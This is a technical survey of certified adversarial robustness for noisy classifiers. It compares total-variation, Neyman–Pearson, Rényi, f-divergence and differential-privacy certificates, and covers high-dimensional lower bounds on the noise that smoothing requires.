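One approach in generalisation theory applies contraction to training steps to bound the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. If each update adds noise to the weights, later updates obscure the influence of examples used earlier. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) uses Dobrushin's coefficient to quantify this decay. *Privacy Amplification of Iterative Algorithms via Contraction Coefficients* (2020) extends the coefficient to a divergence that matches differential privacy and obtains tighter privacy bounds for noisy gradient descent. Projecting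 the weights onto a bounded set limits their range, as clipping does for features.

He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, apply contraction to layers instead. For $n$ training examples $(X_i,Y_i)$ and trained weights $W$, they bound the expected gap by

$$\frac{s\sqrt2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\eta\,I(X_i;W\mid Y_i)+I(Y_i;W)} ,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, $s$ measures the spread of the loss, and $\eta$ is the product of the layers' coefficients. The label never passes through the network, so noise does not reduce the second term. If the two terms start out equal, no amount of contraction can lower the bound by more than 29%.

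Their coefficient for Gaussian noise is too small for features between −1 and 1. For $d$ such features, they use a diameter of $\sqrt{2d}$ instead of $2\sqrt d$, because the proof replaces $(a-b)^2$ with $a^2+b^2$, which is smaller when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs. For one tanh feature with $\sigma=1$, their formula gives 0.52 instead of 0.68. The coefficient remains valid for activations between 0 and 1, since their diameter is only $\sqrt d$.

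He and colleagues also analyse dropout, which sets each feature to zero with probability $\delta$. For $d$ features, the coefficient for mutual information is $1-\delta^d$, which is about 0.999 when $d=10$ and $\delta=0.5$. In their numerical example, deeper and narrower networks have smaller bounds, and the best width for an added layer is a single neuron. They attribute the single-neuron result to a worst-case estimate of the information in the weights. A small gap between performance on old and new data is compatible with poor accuracy, since a network that guesses at random performs equally badly on both.

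### Trained networks

The product bound holds for any trained network that clips its features and adds fresh Gaussian noise before each later stage. It depends only on the first layer's $\varepsilon_1$, the clipping radii and the noise levels. The accuracy cap follows from the same numbers, so a designer can reject a configuration whose cap is too low before training it.

The theory does not predict how much accuracy training can recover below the cap, or how far a trained network's actual contraction exceeds the guaranteed amount. Zhou and colleagues and He and colleagues illustrate their theorems with calculations, not with attacks on trained image classifiers. The robustness experiments in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) use trained networks but inject noise into one selected layer at a time. They freeze the weights up to that layer and retrain the later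 ones for ten epochs on unaltered data, comparing equal noise on every feature with noise shaped to match the changes that altered inputs cause. These experiments test the shape of the noise, but not whether several noisy layers can match one noisy layer's accuracy at the same certified $\varepsilon$.

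## Total-variation certificates compared with randomised smoothing

A smoothed classifier returns only the most probable label, so a bound on its output distribution is useful only if it shows that this label cannot change, which a TV bound does through a margin rule. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a stronger guarantee from the same Gaussian noise and class probabilities. The two certified radii nearly coincide when the top two labels are almost equally probable. As the top label's probability approaches 1, the TV radius approaches $1.35\sigma$, while the radius from Cohen and colleagues grows without limit.

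### The margin rule and the TV radius

Recall that a permitted change can lower the leading label's probability by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise any other label's by at most $\varepsilon$, so the leader stays ahead if

$$p_1-p_2>2\varepsilon .$$

The factor of 2 is the best possible using TV distance alone, because moving probability directly from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by twice the amount moved. In the earlier example, "cat" has probability 0.70 and "dog" has 0.20. Moving 0.25 from "cat" to "dog" produces a tie at 0.45, and the TV distance is 0.25, half the original gap.

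With Gaussian noise on the input, $\varepsilon=2\Phi(r/2\sigma)-1$. Substituting this into the margin rule and solving for $r$ gives the TV radius

$$R_{\mathrm{TV}}=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac12+\frac{p_1-p_2}{4}\right).$$

For the cat image, this is $0.64\sigma$. The gap $p_1-p_2$ cannot exceed 1, so the radius cannot exceed $2\sigma\Phi^{-1}(3/4)\approx1.349\sigma$.

### The radius from the Neyman–Pearson lemma

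Cohen and colleagues start from the known probability of a label at the original input and ask how far an attack can lower it. Let $P$ be the distribution of the noisy input before the attack and $Q$ its distribution afterwards, with densities $P(z)$ and $Q(z)$. The base classifier, the network that labels each noisy input, returns "cat" on some region $A$ with $P(A)=p_1$. The shape of $A$ is unknown, so they find the region of probability $p_1$ under $P$ that has the smallest probability under $Q$.

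To build this worst region, collect the points where the ratio $Q(z)/P(z)$ is lowest until their total probability under $P$ reaches $p_1$. Call the result $S$, and let $t$ be the highest ratio inside it. For any other region $A$ with $P(A)=P(S)$,

$$Q(A)-Q(S)=Q(A\setminus S)-Q(S\setminus A)\ \ge\ t\,\big[P(A\setminus S)-P(S\setminus A)\big]=0 .$$

The inequality holds because the ratio is at least $t$ outside $S$ and at most $t$ inside it. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 to find the most powerful statistical tests. The argument also works for a random base classifier if we replace the fixed region with the classifier's probability of answering "cat" at each point.

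For two Gaussians whose centres are a distance $r$ apart, the ratio increases steadily in the direction of the attack. The worst region is therefore a half-space, and its edge lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$ beyond the original input in that direction. The attack moves the centre of the noise a distance $r$ towards this edge, so the probability of "cat" falls to no less than

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\frac r\sigma\right).$$

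Collecting the points with the highest ratios instead shows that the runner-up's probability rises to no more than $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_2)+r/\sigma)$. The leader stays ahead as long as its lower limit exceeds this upper limit. Since $\Phi$ is increasing, one can compare the arguments directly, which gives

$$R=\frac\sigma2\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

With two classes, this simplifies to $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$. For the three-class cat image, it is $0.68\sigma$, slightly more than the TV radius of $0.64\sigma$.

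Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius follows from $p_1$ and $p_2$ alone. The worst regions for the leader and the runner-up are half-spaces facing opposite ways. They don't overlap if $p_1+p_2\le1$, so a single base classifier can have both, and an attack just beyond $R$ changes that classifier's majority label. Certifying a larger radius requires more information about the network, such as its class probabilities under a second kind of noise. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) obtains larger certificates for decision trees by using the trees' structure.

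### Why the TV radius stops growing

With two classes, the radii are as follows.

| $p_1$ | TV radius | Cohen and colleagues' radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $0.251\sigma$ | $0.253\sigma$ |
| 0.9 | $1.049\sigma$ | $1.282\sigma$ |
| 0.99 | $1.318\sigma$ | $2.326\sigma$ |
| approaching 1 | $1.349\sigma$ | unbounded |

Shifting a Gaussian changes middling probabilities most. At $r=1.349\sigma$, the largest change is from 0.75 to 0.25, so the TV distance is 0.5. The margin rule therefore allows for a drop of 0.5 in any label's probability, even one that starts at 0.99, although this shift can lower 0.99 only to 0.84. The two radii agree near $p_1=0.5$ because the labels at risk there have middling probabilities.

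For a two-class linear classifier, Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and that their certified radius equals the true distance from the input to the decision boundary. For an image $3\sigma$ from the boundary, $p_1$ is 0.9987 and their radius is $3\sigma$, while the TV radius is only $1.34\sigma$.

The TV radius can also be much smaller than Cohen and colleagues' radius when the leading label has a moderate probability and every rival is rare. If the leading label has probability 0.50 and fifty others have 0.01 each, Cohen and colleagues' radius is $1.16\sigma$ and the TV radius is $0.62\sigma$. The TV radius is smaller because the TV bound allows for a much larger rise in a rival's probability than an attack of size $0.62\sigma$ can cause when that probability starts at 0.01.

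Both radii guarantee only that the leader stays ahead, possibly by a very small margin. In practice, the classifier estimates the winner from a limited number of runs and abstains if the result is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attack slightly inside the certified radius can therefore force frequent abstentions, and they suggest certifying a margin instead. With two classes and $p_1=0.9$, requiring the leader to keep a probability of at least 0.6 reduces their radius from $1.28\sigma$ to $1.03\sigma$, and the TV radius from $1.05\sigma$ to $0.77\sigma$.

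### Recovering the full curve with hockey-stick divergences

The Neyman–Pearson argument seems quite different from the data-processing inequality, but a family of divergences connects them. For each $t>0$, the hockey-stick divergence is

$$H_t(P,Q)=\max_A\,\big[P(A)-t\,Q(A)\big].$$

At $t=1$, $H_t$ is the TV distance. Like TV distance, every $H_t$ obeys the data-processing inequality because each event at the output corresponds to an event at the noisy layer. If the later layers are random, one can treat their random numbers as an extra input. These numbers have the same distribution with and without the attack, so including them leaves $H_t$ unchanged.

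Rearranging the definition gives a lower limit on the probability of any event after the attack:

$$Q(A)\ \ge\ \frac{P(A)-H_t(P,Q)}{t}.$$

For two Gaussians with centres a distance $r$ apart,

$$H_t=\Phi\!\left(\frac r{2\sigma}-\frac{\sigma\log t}{r}\right)-t\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac r{2\sigma}-\frac{\sigma\log t}{r}\right).$$

The table applies these formulas to a label with probability 0.99 and an attack of size $r=\sigma$.

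| $t$ | Lower limit after the attack |
|---|---|
| 1 (TV distance) | 0.607 |
| 0.5 | 0.789 |
| 0.25 | 0.891 |
| 0.161 | 0.908 |
| 0.1 | 0.890 |

The best value, at $t\approx0.161$, is exactly the Neyman–Pearson limit. The Neyman–Pearson worst region $S$ consists of the points where $P(z)$ exceeds $t\,Q(z)$ for some $t$. This region also maximises $P(A)-t\,Q(A)$, so $H_t=P(S)-t\,Q(S)$. Substituting this into the lower limit, with $P(A)=P(S)$, gives $Q(A)\ge Q(S)$. Each starting probability has its own best $t$, and using it each time recovers the whole curve.

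Cohen and colleagues' certificate therefore also follows from the data-processing inequality. A TV certificate applies the inequality only at $t=1$. This value of $t$ is the best choice only when the label's probability is $\Phi(r/2\sigma)$, or 0.69 in this example.

### Differential privacy

The privacy condition that Lecuyer and colleagues use, $P(A)\le e^\eta Q(A)+\delta$ for every event, is the same as $H_{e^\eta}(P,Q)\le\delta$. Their method, PixelDP, applies this condition in both directions. The leader's probability after the attack is then at least $(p_1-\delta)/e^\eta$, and no rival's exceeds $e^\eta p_2+\delta$. The prediction cannot change if

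$$p_1>e^{2\eta}p_2+(1+e^\eta)\,\delta .$$

With $\eta=0$, this is the margin rule, with $\delta$ in place of $\varepsilon$.

To obtain a radius, Lecuyer and colleagues use the standard privacy formula for Gaussian noise, $\delta=1.25\exp(-\sigma^2\eta^2/2r^2)$, which requires $0<\eta\le1$. Solving for $r$ gives

$$R_{\mathrm{DP}}=\max_{\eta}\ \frac{\sigma\eta}{\sqrt{2\log\dfrac{1.25\,(1+e^\eta)}{p_1-e^{2\eta}p_2}}},$$

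where the maximum is over values of $\eta$ up to 1 that keep the denominator $p_1-e^{2\eta}p_2$ positive. With two classes, the radius is $0.06\sigma$ at $p_1=0.6$ and $0.55\sigma$ at $p_1=0.99$, and it never exceeds $0.57\sigma$. The standard formula is to blame for these small values, not the privacy condition. With the exact $\delta$ for Gaussian noise, the choice $\eta=0$ would already give the TV radius.

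### Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy condition with the Rényi divergence. For distributions over labels and an order $\beta>1$, it is

$$D_\beta(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac1{\beta-1}\log\sum_kQ(k)^\beta P(k)^{1-\beta}.$$

Their proof finds the smallest divergence that could change the leading label. With two classes, the nearest distribution without the original leader is an even split, and the divergence from $(p_1,p_2)$ to that split is the threshold. With more classes, the threshold is

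$$T_\beta=-\log\!\left(1-p_1-p_2+2\left(\frac{p_1^{1-\beta}+p_2^{1-\beta}}2\right)^{\!1/(1-\beta)}\right).$$

The Rényi divergence also obeys the data-processing inequality, and between the two Gaussians it equals $\beta r^2/2\sigma^2$. The label is therefore safe as long as this value is below $T_\beta$. Choosing the best order gives

$$R_{\text{Rényi}}=\sigma\,\sup_{\beta>1}\sqrt{\frac{2T_\beta}{\beta}} .$$

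When Cohen and colleagues restate this result in an appendix, they misprint the exponent $1/(1-\beta)$ as $1-\beta$.

With two classes, the Rényi radius is smaller than the TV radius until $p_1$ reaches about 0.91. Above that, it is larger and grows without limit as $p_1$ approaches 1. The Rényi divergence gives much more weight than TV distance to outcomes that are rare under one distribution and common under the other, so it is large when a label with probability 0.01 becomes the winner.

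Converting a Rényi bound to a TV bound loses this advantage. In their 2019 paper, Pinot and colleagues prove that a Rényi divergence of $D$ implies a TV distance of at most

$$\frac32\sqrt{\sqrt{1+\frac{4D}9}-1}\,.$$

The lowest order they allow is $\beta=1$, where the Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence and $D=r^2/2\sigma^2$. Combining their conversion with the margin rule gives the radius

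$$\sigma\,(p_1-p_2)\sqrt{1+\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{18}}\,,$$

which cannot exceed $1.03\sigma$. The exact TV formula in Pinot and colleagues' 2021 paper raises that limit to $1.35\sigma$.

### f-divergences

TV distance, the KL divergence and the hockey-stick divergences are all f-divergences. An f-divergence averages a convex function $f$ of the density ratio:

$$D_f(Q\,\|\,P)=\int P(z)\,f\!\left(\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\right)dz .$$

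TV distance uses $f(u)=|u-1|/2$, and KL divergence uses $f(u)=u\log u$. The hockey-stick divergence from $Q$ to $P$ uses $f(u)=\max(u-t,0)$, whose graph is shaped like a hockey stick.

*A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) handles any f-divergence and any noise distribution. The method replaces the set of noise distributions an attacker can produce with a larger set containing every distribution $Q$ whose divergence from $P$ is at most some $\epsilon_f$. It then searches this set for the distribution under which the leader does worst. If the leader still wins under that distribution, no permitted attack can change the label.

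This search appears to involve a distribution over every possible noisy image, but it reduces to three numbers. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) sets it up by scoring each outcome as $+1$ for the leader, $-1$ for the runner-up and 0 for any other label. The worst $Q$ can have the same density ratio throughout each group, because averaging the ratio within a group leaves the score unchanged and cannot increase the divergence. Let the three ratios be $u_1,u_2,u_3$ and let $p_0=1-p_1-p_2$. The problem is then to minimise

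$$p_1u_1-p_2u_2$$

over nonnegative ratios, subject to

$$p_1u_1+p_2u_2+p_0u_3=1,\qquad p_1f(u_1)+p_2f(u_2)+p_0f(u_3)\le\epsilon_f .$$

The first constraint ensures that $Q$ is a probability distribution. A positive minimum certifies the label against that runner-up. The problem is convex, and its size does not depend on the size of the network.

The KL divergence allows a closed form. The nearest tie gives the leader and the runner-up probabilities proportional to $\sqrt{p_1p_2}$, while the other labels keep their original proportions. The divergence at this tie is $-\log(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2)$, which leads to the radius

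$$R_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sigma\sqrt{-2\log\!\left(1-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2})^2\right)} .$$

*CRFL* (2021) uses a closed form for the KL divergence in federated learning, where many participants jointly train one model. The attacker sends poisoned updates to plant a backdoor, so the method adds noise to the model's weights, and the certificate limits how far the attack may move the weights.

*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* adds noise to both the weights and the input. If the two noises are independent, the weight noise does not change the divergence between the original and attacked inputs, because it has the same distribution for both. It affects the certificate only by changing $p_1$ and $p_2$.

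### Numerical comparison for Gaussian noise

*Extensions and limitations of randomized smoothing for robustness guarantees* (Hayes, 2020) compared radii from several divergences, including the Hellinger distance and the chi-squared divergence, for which $f(u)=(u-1)^2$. The following two-class radii are in units of $\sigma$ and include the corrections explained below.

| Method | $p_1=0.6$ | $p_1=0.9$ | $p_1=0.99$ | Limit as $p_1\to1$ |
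|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Rényi converted to TV (Pinot and colleagues, 2019) | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.20 | 0.94 | 1.43 | 1.67 |
| KL or chi-squared divergence | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.80 | unbounded |
| Rényi, best order (Li and colleagues) | 0.20 | 1.03 | 1.91 | unbounded |
| TV distance | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.35 |
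| Neyman–Pearson (Cohen and colleagues) | 0.25 | 1.28 | 2.33 | unbounded |

The Hellinger distance, the KL divergence and the chi-squared divergence correspond to Rényi orders of one half, 1 and 2. With two classes, the best order lies between 1 and 2, which is why Li and colleagues' radius is the largest of the four.

Hayes prints two incorrect formulas. One is the TV radius, which has $(p_1-p_2)/2$ where it should have $(p_1-p_2)/4$. With two classes, the misprint gives $2\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_1)$, twice the largest radius certifiable from $p_1$. The correct formula follows from the other columns of the same table.

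Hayes gives the KL divergence between the two Gaussians as $r^2/\sigma^2$, but for noise of variance $\sigma^2$ it is $r^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The printed KL radius is therefore too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which affects the paper's conclusions. Hayes ranks the KL divergence below the chi-squared divergence, and below the Hellinger distance for $p_1$ up to 0.998. With the correct value and two classes, KL gives the same radius as chi-squared and a larger one than Hellinger at every $p_1$ between 0.5 and 1.

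### Other noise distributions

How loose a TV certificate is depends on the noise, and with uniform noise it is exact. Suppose each pixel value receives independent uniform noise between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. The noisy images are then spread evenly over a cube, and an attack shifts the cube. The two densities are equal where the original and shifted cubes overlap, and elsewhere one of them is zero. The only useful threshold is $t=1$, so Lee and colleagues find that the exact lower limit on a label's probability is $p_1$ minus the TV distance, or zero if that is negative.

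Changing one pixel by $r$ moves a fraction $r/2\gamma$ of the cube outside the overlap. With two classes, the label keeps its majority if $p_1-r/2\gamma>1/2$. This gives the $\ell_1$ radius $\gamma(2p_1-1)$, which also holds when the attack spreads the change over several pixels. The radius can never exceed $\gamma$. This limit comes from the uniform noise, not from the use of TV distance.

For discrete noise, Lee and colleagues compute the exact limit with a greedy version of the Neyman–Pearson argument. They group the noisy inputs by density ratio and assign them to the label until it reaches its known probability, starting with the inputs whose probability the attack reduces by the largest factor.

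For example, suppose the noise flips each pixel of a black-and-white image with probability 0.2, the label has probability 0.9, and an attacker changes one pixel. The noisy images that show this pixel's original value have total probability 0.8 before the attack and 0.2 after it. In the worst case, all of these images receive the label and account for 0.8 of its 0.9. The remaining 0.1 then comes from images that show the other value. The attack makes these images four times as likely, so their contribution grows to 0.4. The label therefore keeps a probability of at least $0.2+0.4=0.6$ and still wins the vote. The TV distance is $0.8-0.2=0.6$, so the TV bound guarantees only $0.9-0.6=0.3$ and cannot certify the image.

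With Laplace noise of scale $\lambda$ and an $\ell_1$ attack, the privacy condition holds with $\delta=0$ and $\eta=r/\lambda$. Lecuyer and colleagues' condition then gives the radius $\frac\lambda2\log(p_1/p_2)$, while Li and colleagues prove a radius of $-\lambda\log(1-p_1+p_2)$, which is the best possible for two classes. At $p_1=0.99$, these radii are $2.30\lambda$ and $3.91\lambda$. Changing one pixel value by $r$ produces a TV distance of $1-e^{-r/2\lambda}$, so the TV radius is at most $2\lambda\log2\approx1.39\lambda$, however confident the classifier is. Differential privacy gives the smallest radius for Gaussian noise, but for Laplace noise and a confident classifier it gives a larger radius than TV distance.

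### Noise in a hidden layer

Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for noise on the input, but it applies to any base classifier, deterministic or random. One can therefore treat the features $g(x)$ as the input and the later layers $h$ as the base classifier. The theorem certifies a radius $R$ in feature space. An input change of norm $r$ moves the features by at most $Lr$, so the certified radius at the input is

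$$\frac RL=\frac{\sigma}{2L}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

The TV radius is also divided by $L$. With $L=2$, $\sigma=1$, two classes and $p_1=0.99$, Cohen and colleagues' radius becomes 1.16 and the TV radius 0.66. Because both radii shrink by the same factor, placing noise in a hidden layer is no reason to prefer one certificate to the other. The later layers may add more noise, because the theorem allows a random base classifier.

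### Guarantees for a single draw

The Neyman–Pearson bound also applies to a network that answers with a single draw. For an image whose correct label has probability 0.99 before an attack, the table gives the minimum probability that each method guarantees for that label afterwards.

| Attack size | TV distance | Entropy bound (Pinot and colleagues, 2019) | Neyman–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
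| $\sigma$ | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| $2\sigma$ | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

At $r=\sigma$, the TV bound allows the error rate on this image to rise from 1% to 39%, while the exact limit is about 9%.

The entropy bound comes from Pinot and colleagues, who use it to limit how much an attack can raise the average error rate. If the Rényi divergence is at most $D$, the increase is at most

$$1-e^{-D}\,\mathbb E_x\!\left[e^{-\mathcal H(m(x))}\right],$$

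where $\mathcal H(m(x))=-\sum_km(x)_k\log m(x)_k$ is the Shannon entropy of the output, a measure of its randomness. The table applies the bound to one image with two classes and uses the KL divergence for $D$.

The proof bounds the probability that two independent runs disagree when one receives the original image and the other the attacked image. Two runs on the same image can also disagree, so the entropy bound allows an increase of 5 percentage points for this image even with no attack ($r=0$). The TV bound falls to zero at $r=0$ and is tighter for very small attacks, but at $r=0.5\sigma$ the entropy bound is slightly tighter because it uses the near-certainty of the output.

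With voting, the exact smoothed classifier returns the same label for every input within the certified radius, so the TV distance between any two of those answers is zero. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this in *Robust Privacy* to hide users' inputs. They prove that if a certificate holds with confidence $1-\alpha$, someone who sees only the released label has an advantage of at most $\alpha/2$ in telling the true input from a neighbour within the radius. In one experiment, an attack that reconstructs faces from a model's answers succeeded 73% of the time without smoothing and 4% with it. A vote over finitely many runs can still vary near the edge of the radius, where the leading label may be only just ahead, so the released label may reveal more there.

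### Advantages of TV distance

A designer can state a TV bound before training the later layers or running the network. Computing it requires $\sigma$ and a bound on $L$, but no estimate of $p_1$. The $\varepsilon$ holds for every input and every event, including events that involve several labels, such as "the network reports some kind of vehicle".

The Neyman–Pearson curve also holds for every input and event, but it is a function of the starting probability. Because $\varepsilon$ is a single number, a designer can put it in a specification or add it directly to an error rate, as in $R_{\mathrm{adv}}\le R+\varepsilon$.

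TV distance also bounds the change in the average of a numerical output. If the output always lies between 0 and $b$, its average changes by at most $b\varepsilon$. This is because the average is the integral, over $s$ from 0 to $b$, of the probability that the output exceeds $s$, and each of these probabilities changes by at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if a network counts between 0 and 50 objects in an image and $\varepsilon=0.10$, a permitted attack changes the average count by at most 5. Lecuyer and colleagues use the same integral to extend the privacy condition to average class scores.

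The triangle inequality makes it easy to account for other sources of error. Suppose a computer's random-number generator produces noise that is not exactly Gaussian, but the resulting output distribution is within $\kappa$ of the ideal one for every input. The original and attacked output distributions are then at most $\varepsilon+2\kappa$ apart. With $\varepsilon=0.10$ and $\kappa=0.001$, this bound is 0.102.

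For Gaussian noise of fixed scale, combining several shifts is as easy with the exact curve as with TV distance, because one can add the shifts and then apply the formula. TV distance is more useful when the exact curve is hard to compute. With multiplicative noise, for instance, the worst regions are generally not half-spaces. The KL bound derived earlier still gives a valid $\varepsilon$, and the margin rule turns it into a certificate for the majority label.

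## Impossibility proofs in high dimension

With Gaussian noise, a certificate against $\ell_2$ attacks does not depend on the number of pixels. But for attacks that change every pixel slightly, the noise needed for a certificate grows with the size of the image. Several proofs from 2020 show that no other noise distribution avoids this growth if the certificate must hold for every base classifier.

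### Converting norms

For a change $v$ to $d$ pixel values and any $p\ge2$,

$$\|v\|_2\le d^{\,1/2-1/p}\,\|v\|_p ,$$

with equality when every entry has the same magnitude. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the factor is $\sqrt d$. For $p\le2$ the $\ell_2$ norm is never larger than the $\ell_p$ norm, so there is no such factor.

A common test lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, or 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with $d=3{,}072$, such a change can have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74. On ImageNet photographs, with $d=150{,}528$, it can reach 12.2. The TV radius never exceeds $1.349\sigma$, so a TV certificate that covers these changes requires $\sigma$ above about 1.3 for CIFAR-10 and 9.0 for ImageNet. Both are well above 0.29, the standard deviation of a pixel value spread evenly between 0 and 1.

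The radius from Cohen and colleagues has no upper limit, but certifying against these attacks with less noise requires extreme class probabilities. With two classes and $\sigma=0.5$, certifying against the CIFAR-10 attack requires $p_1$ above 0.9997. For the ImageNet attack, the wrong label must have a probability below $10^{-130}$, which no feasible number of runs could establish.

### The classifier that breaks

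Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, show what such a distribution would have to satisfy. Suppose that, for every base classifier, the smoothed label survives every permitted change wherever $p_1-p_2$ exceeds $\delta$. Then the noise distribution $D$ and its shifted copy $D+v$ must satisfy

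$$\mathrm{TV}(D,D+v)\le\delta\quad\text{for every permitted }v .$$

To prove this, they construct a classifier that fails when the condition does not hold. If the TV distance exceeds $\delta$ for some $v$, there is a set $S$ whose probability under $D$ exceeds its probability under $D+v$ by more than $\delta$. Let $q$ be the probability of $S$ under $D+v$. The classifier returns label 1 with probability $1-q/2$ inside $S$ and $1/2-q/2$ outside it. For any distribution $P$ of noisy inputs, label 1 then has probability

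$$\frac12+\frac{P(S)-q}{2}.$$

Before the attack, the gap between the two labels is $D(S)-q$, which is more than $\delta$. After the attack, the labels tie, so the tie-breaking rule can pick the other label.

For Gaussian noise and a shift of $\sigma$, the best $S$ is a half-space with probability 0.69 before the shift and 0.31 after it. The classifier returns label 1 with probability 0.85 inside the half-space and 0.35 outside. The shift lowers the overall probability of label 1 from 0.69 to 0.50.

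The margin rule guarantees stability only when the gap exceeds twice the TV distance, while this classifier fails at a gap equal to the TV distance. For small Gaussian shifts, the margin rule is closer to the exact limit. At a shift of $0.5\sigma$, the TV distance is 0.20 and the margin rule certifies gaps above 0.39, while the exact limit for two classes is 0.38. A better construction could therefore strengthen the condition by up to a factor of two, without changing how the noise depends on $d$.

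### A lower bound for any noise

Let $\eta$ be noise whose distribution moves by at most $\varepsilon$ in TV distance under every shift of $\ell_p$ norm at most $r$. For $p\ge2$, Blum and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb E\,\|\eta\|_2^2\ \ge\ \frac{r^2d^{\,2-2/p}}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Dividing by $d$ gives the mean squared noise per pixel value. Its lower limit is constant in $d$ for $\ell_2$ attacks and proportional to $d$ for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

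The proof starts with noise on a single number. It divides the line into intervals of width $r$ and selects every interval that is more probable than the one before it. The sum of these increases in probability is the difference between the probabilities that the original noise and the noise shifted by $r$ assign to the union of the selected intervals, so it is at most $\varepsilon$. Since intervals far from zero have almost no probability, and the total increase from there to the most probable interval is at most $\varepsilon$, no interval can have probability greater than $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the noise has to spread over at least ten intervals. A separate argument covers large $\varepsilon$, and together the two arguments show that the mean square of the noise is at least $r^2(1-\varepsilon)/(200\varepsilon^2)$.

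In $d$ dimensions, the same argument applies to the component of the noise along any permitted shift $v$, because projecting onto a line cannot increase TV distance. The longer $v$ is, the larger this component must be. The longest permitted $\ell_\infty$ shifts have every entry equal to $r$ or $-r$, so their $\ell_2$ length is $r\sqrt d$. If $d$ is a power of two, $d$ of these shifts have mutually perpendicular directions. In four dimensions, for example, the directions are $(1,1,1,1)$, $(1,-1,1,-1)$, $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,-1,1)$. The noise must be large along all $d$ directions, and by Pythagoras' theorem the mean squares of its components add up to its mean squared length. For other values of $d$, the proof uses a subset of the pixel values, which is why the constant is 800 instead of 200.

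At least 99% of the pixel values need noise with a variance of order $r^2d^{1-2/p}(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$. If we remove the noisiest pixel value, the remaining ones still satisfy the TV condition in $d-1$ dimensions, so the bound applies again, and repeating this step gives the result.

For an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255, the table compares the Gaussian $\sigma$ with the theorem's lower limit on the root-mean-square noise per pixel value.

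| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Lower limit for any noise, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 6.9 | 48 |
| Lower limit for any noise, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 0.58 | 4.1 |

Noise of 0.09 is mild, so the theorem alone does not rule out a useful 8/255 certificate on CIFAR-10. Blum and colleagues establish how the required noise grows with $d$, but did not try to optimise the constants. For any $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5, every distribution needs at least about a fifteenth as much noise as the Gaussian, however large the image.

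The paper needs two corrections. First, to show that Gaussian noise nearly attains the lower limit, it uses the bound that Devroye and colleagues later withdrew. The conclusion still holds because the two Gaussians have the same covariance, so the exact formula applies and gives a $\sigma$ about 11 times smaller. Second, the theorem shows only that independent pixel noise exceeds some threshold with at least a certain probability. The paper concludes that this noise must be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian, but the Gaussian noise in its corollary satisfies the theorem's conditions.

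### Limits on the certified radius

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, bound the radius instead of the noise. They assume that every pixel value receives independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the certificate uses only $p_1$ and $p_2$. If $p_1\ge1/2$, no such certificate can guarantee an $\ell_p$ radius larger than

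$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2\,d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\left(\frac1{\sqrt{1-p_1}}+\frac1{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

The worst-case classifier sums the pixel values and returns the first label when the total is low and the second when it is high. Raising every pixel value by $r$ raises the total by $dr$, but the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt d$. The attack therefore succeeds once $r$ is of order $\sigma/\sqrt d$. A trained network may behave very differently, but a certificate based only on $p_1$ and $p_2$ gives it the same guarantee as this classifier when those values match.

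With two classes and $p_1=0.99$, the upper limit on the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius is $7.1\sigma/\sqrt d$. Gaussian noise certifies $2.3\sigma/\sqrt d$ when its $\ell_2$ radius is converted to $\ell_\infty$. At $\sigma=0.25$, the limit is 8.1/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1.2/255 on ImageNet, and the Gaussian radius is 2.7/255 and 0.4/255, respectively.

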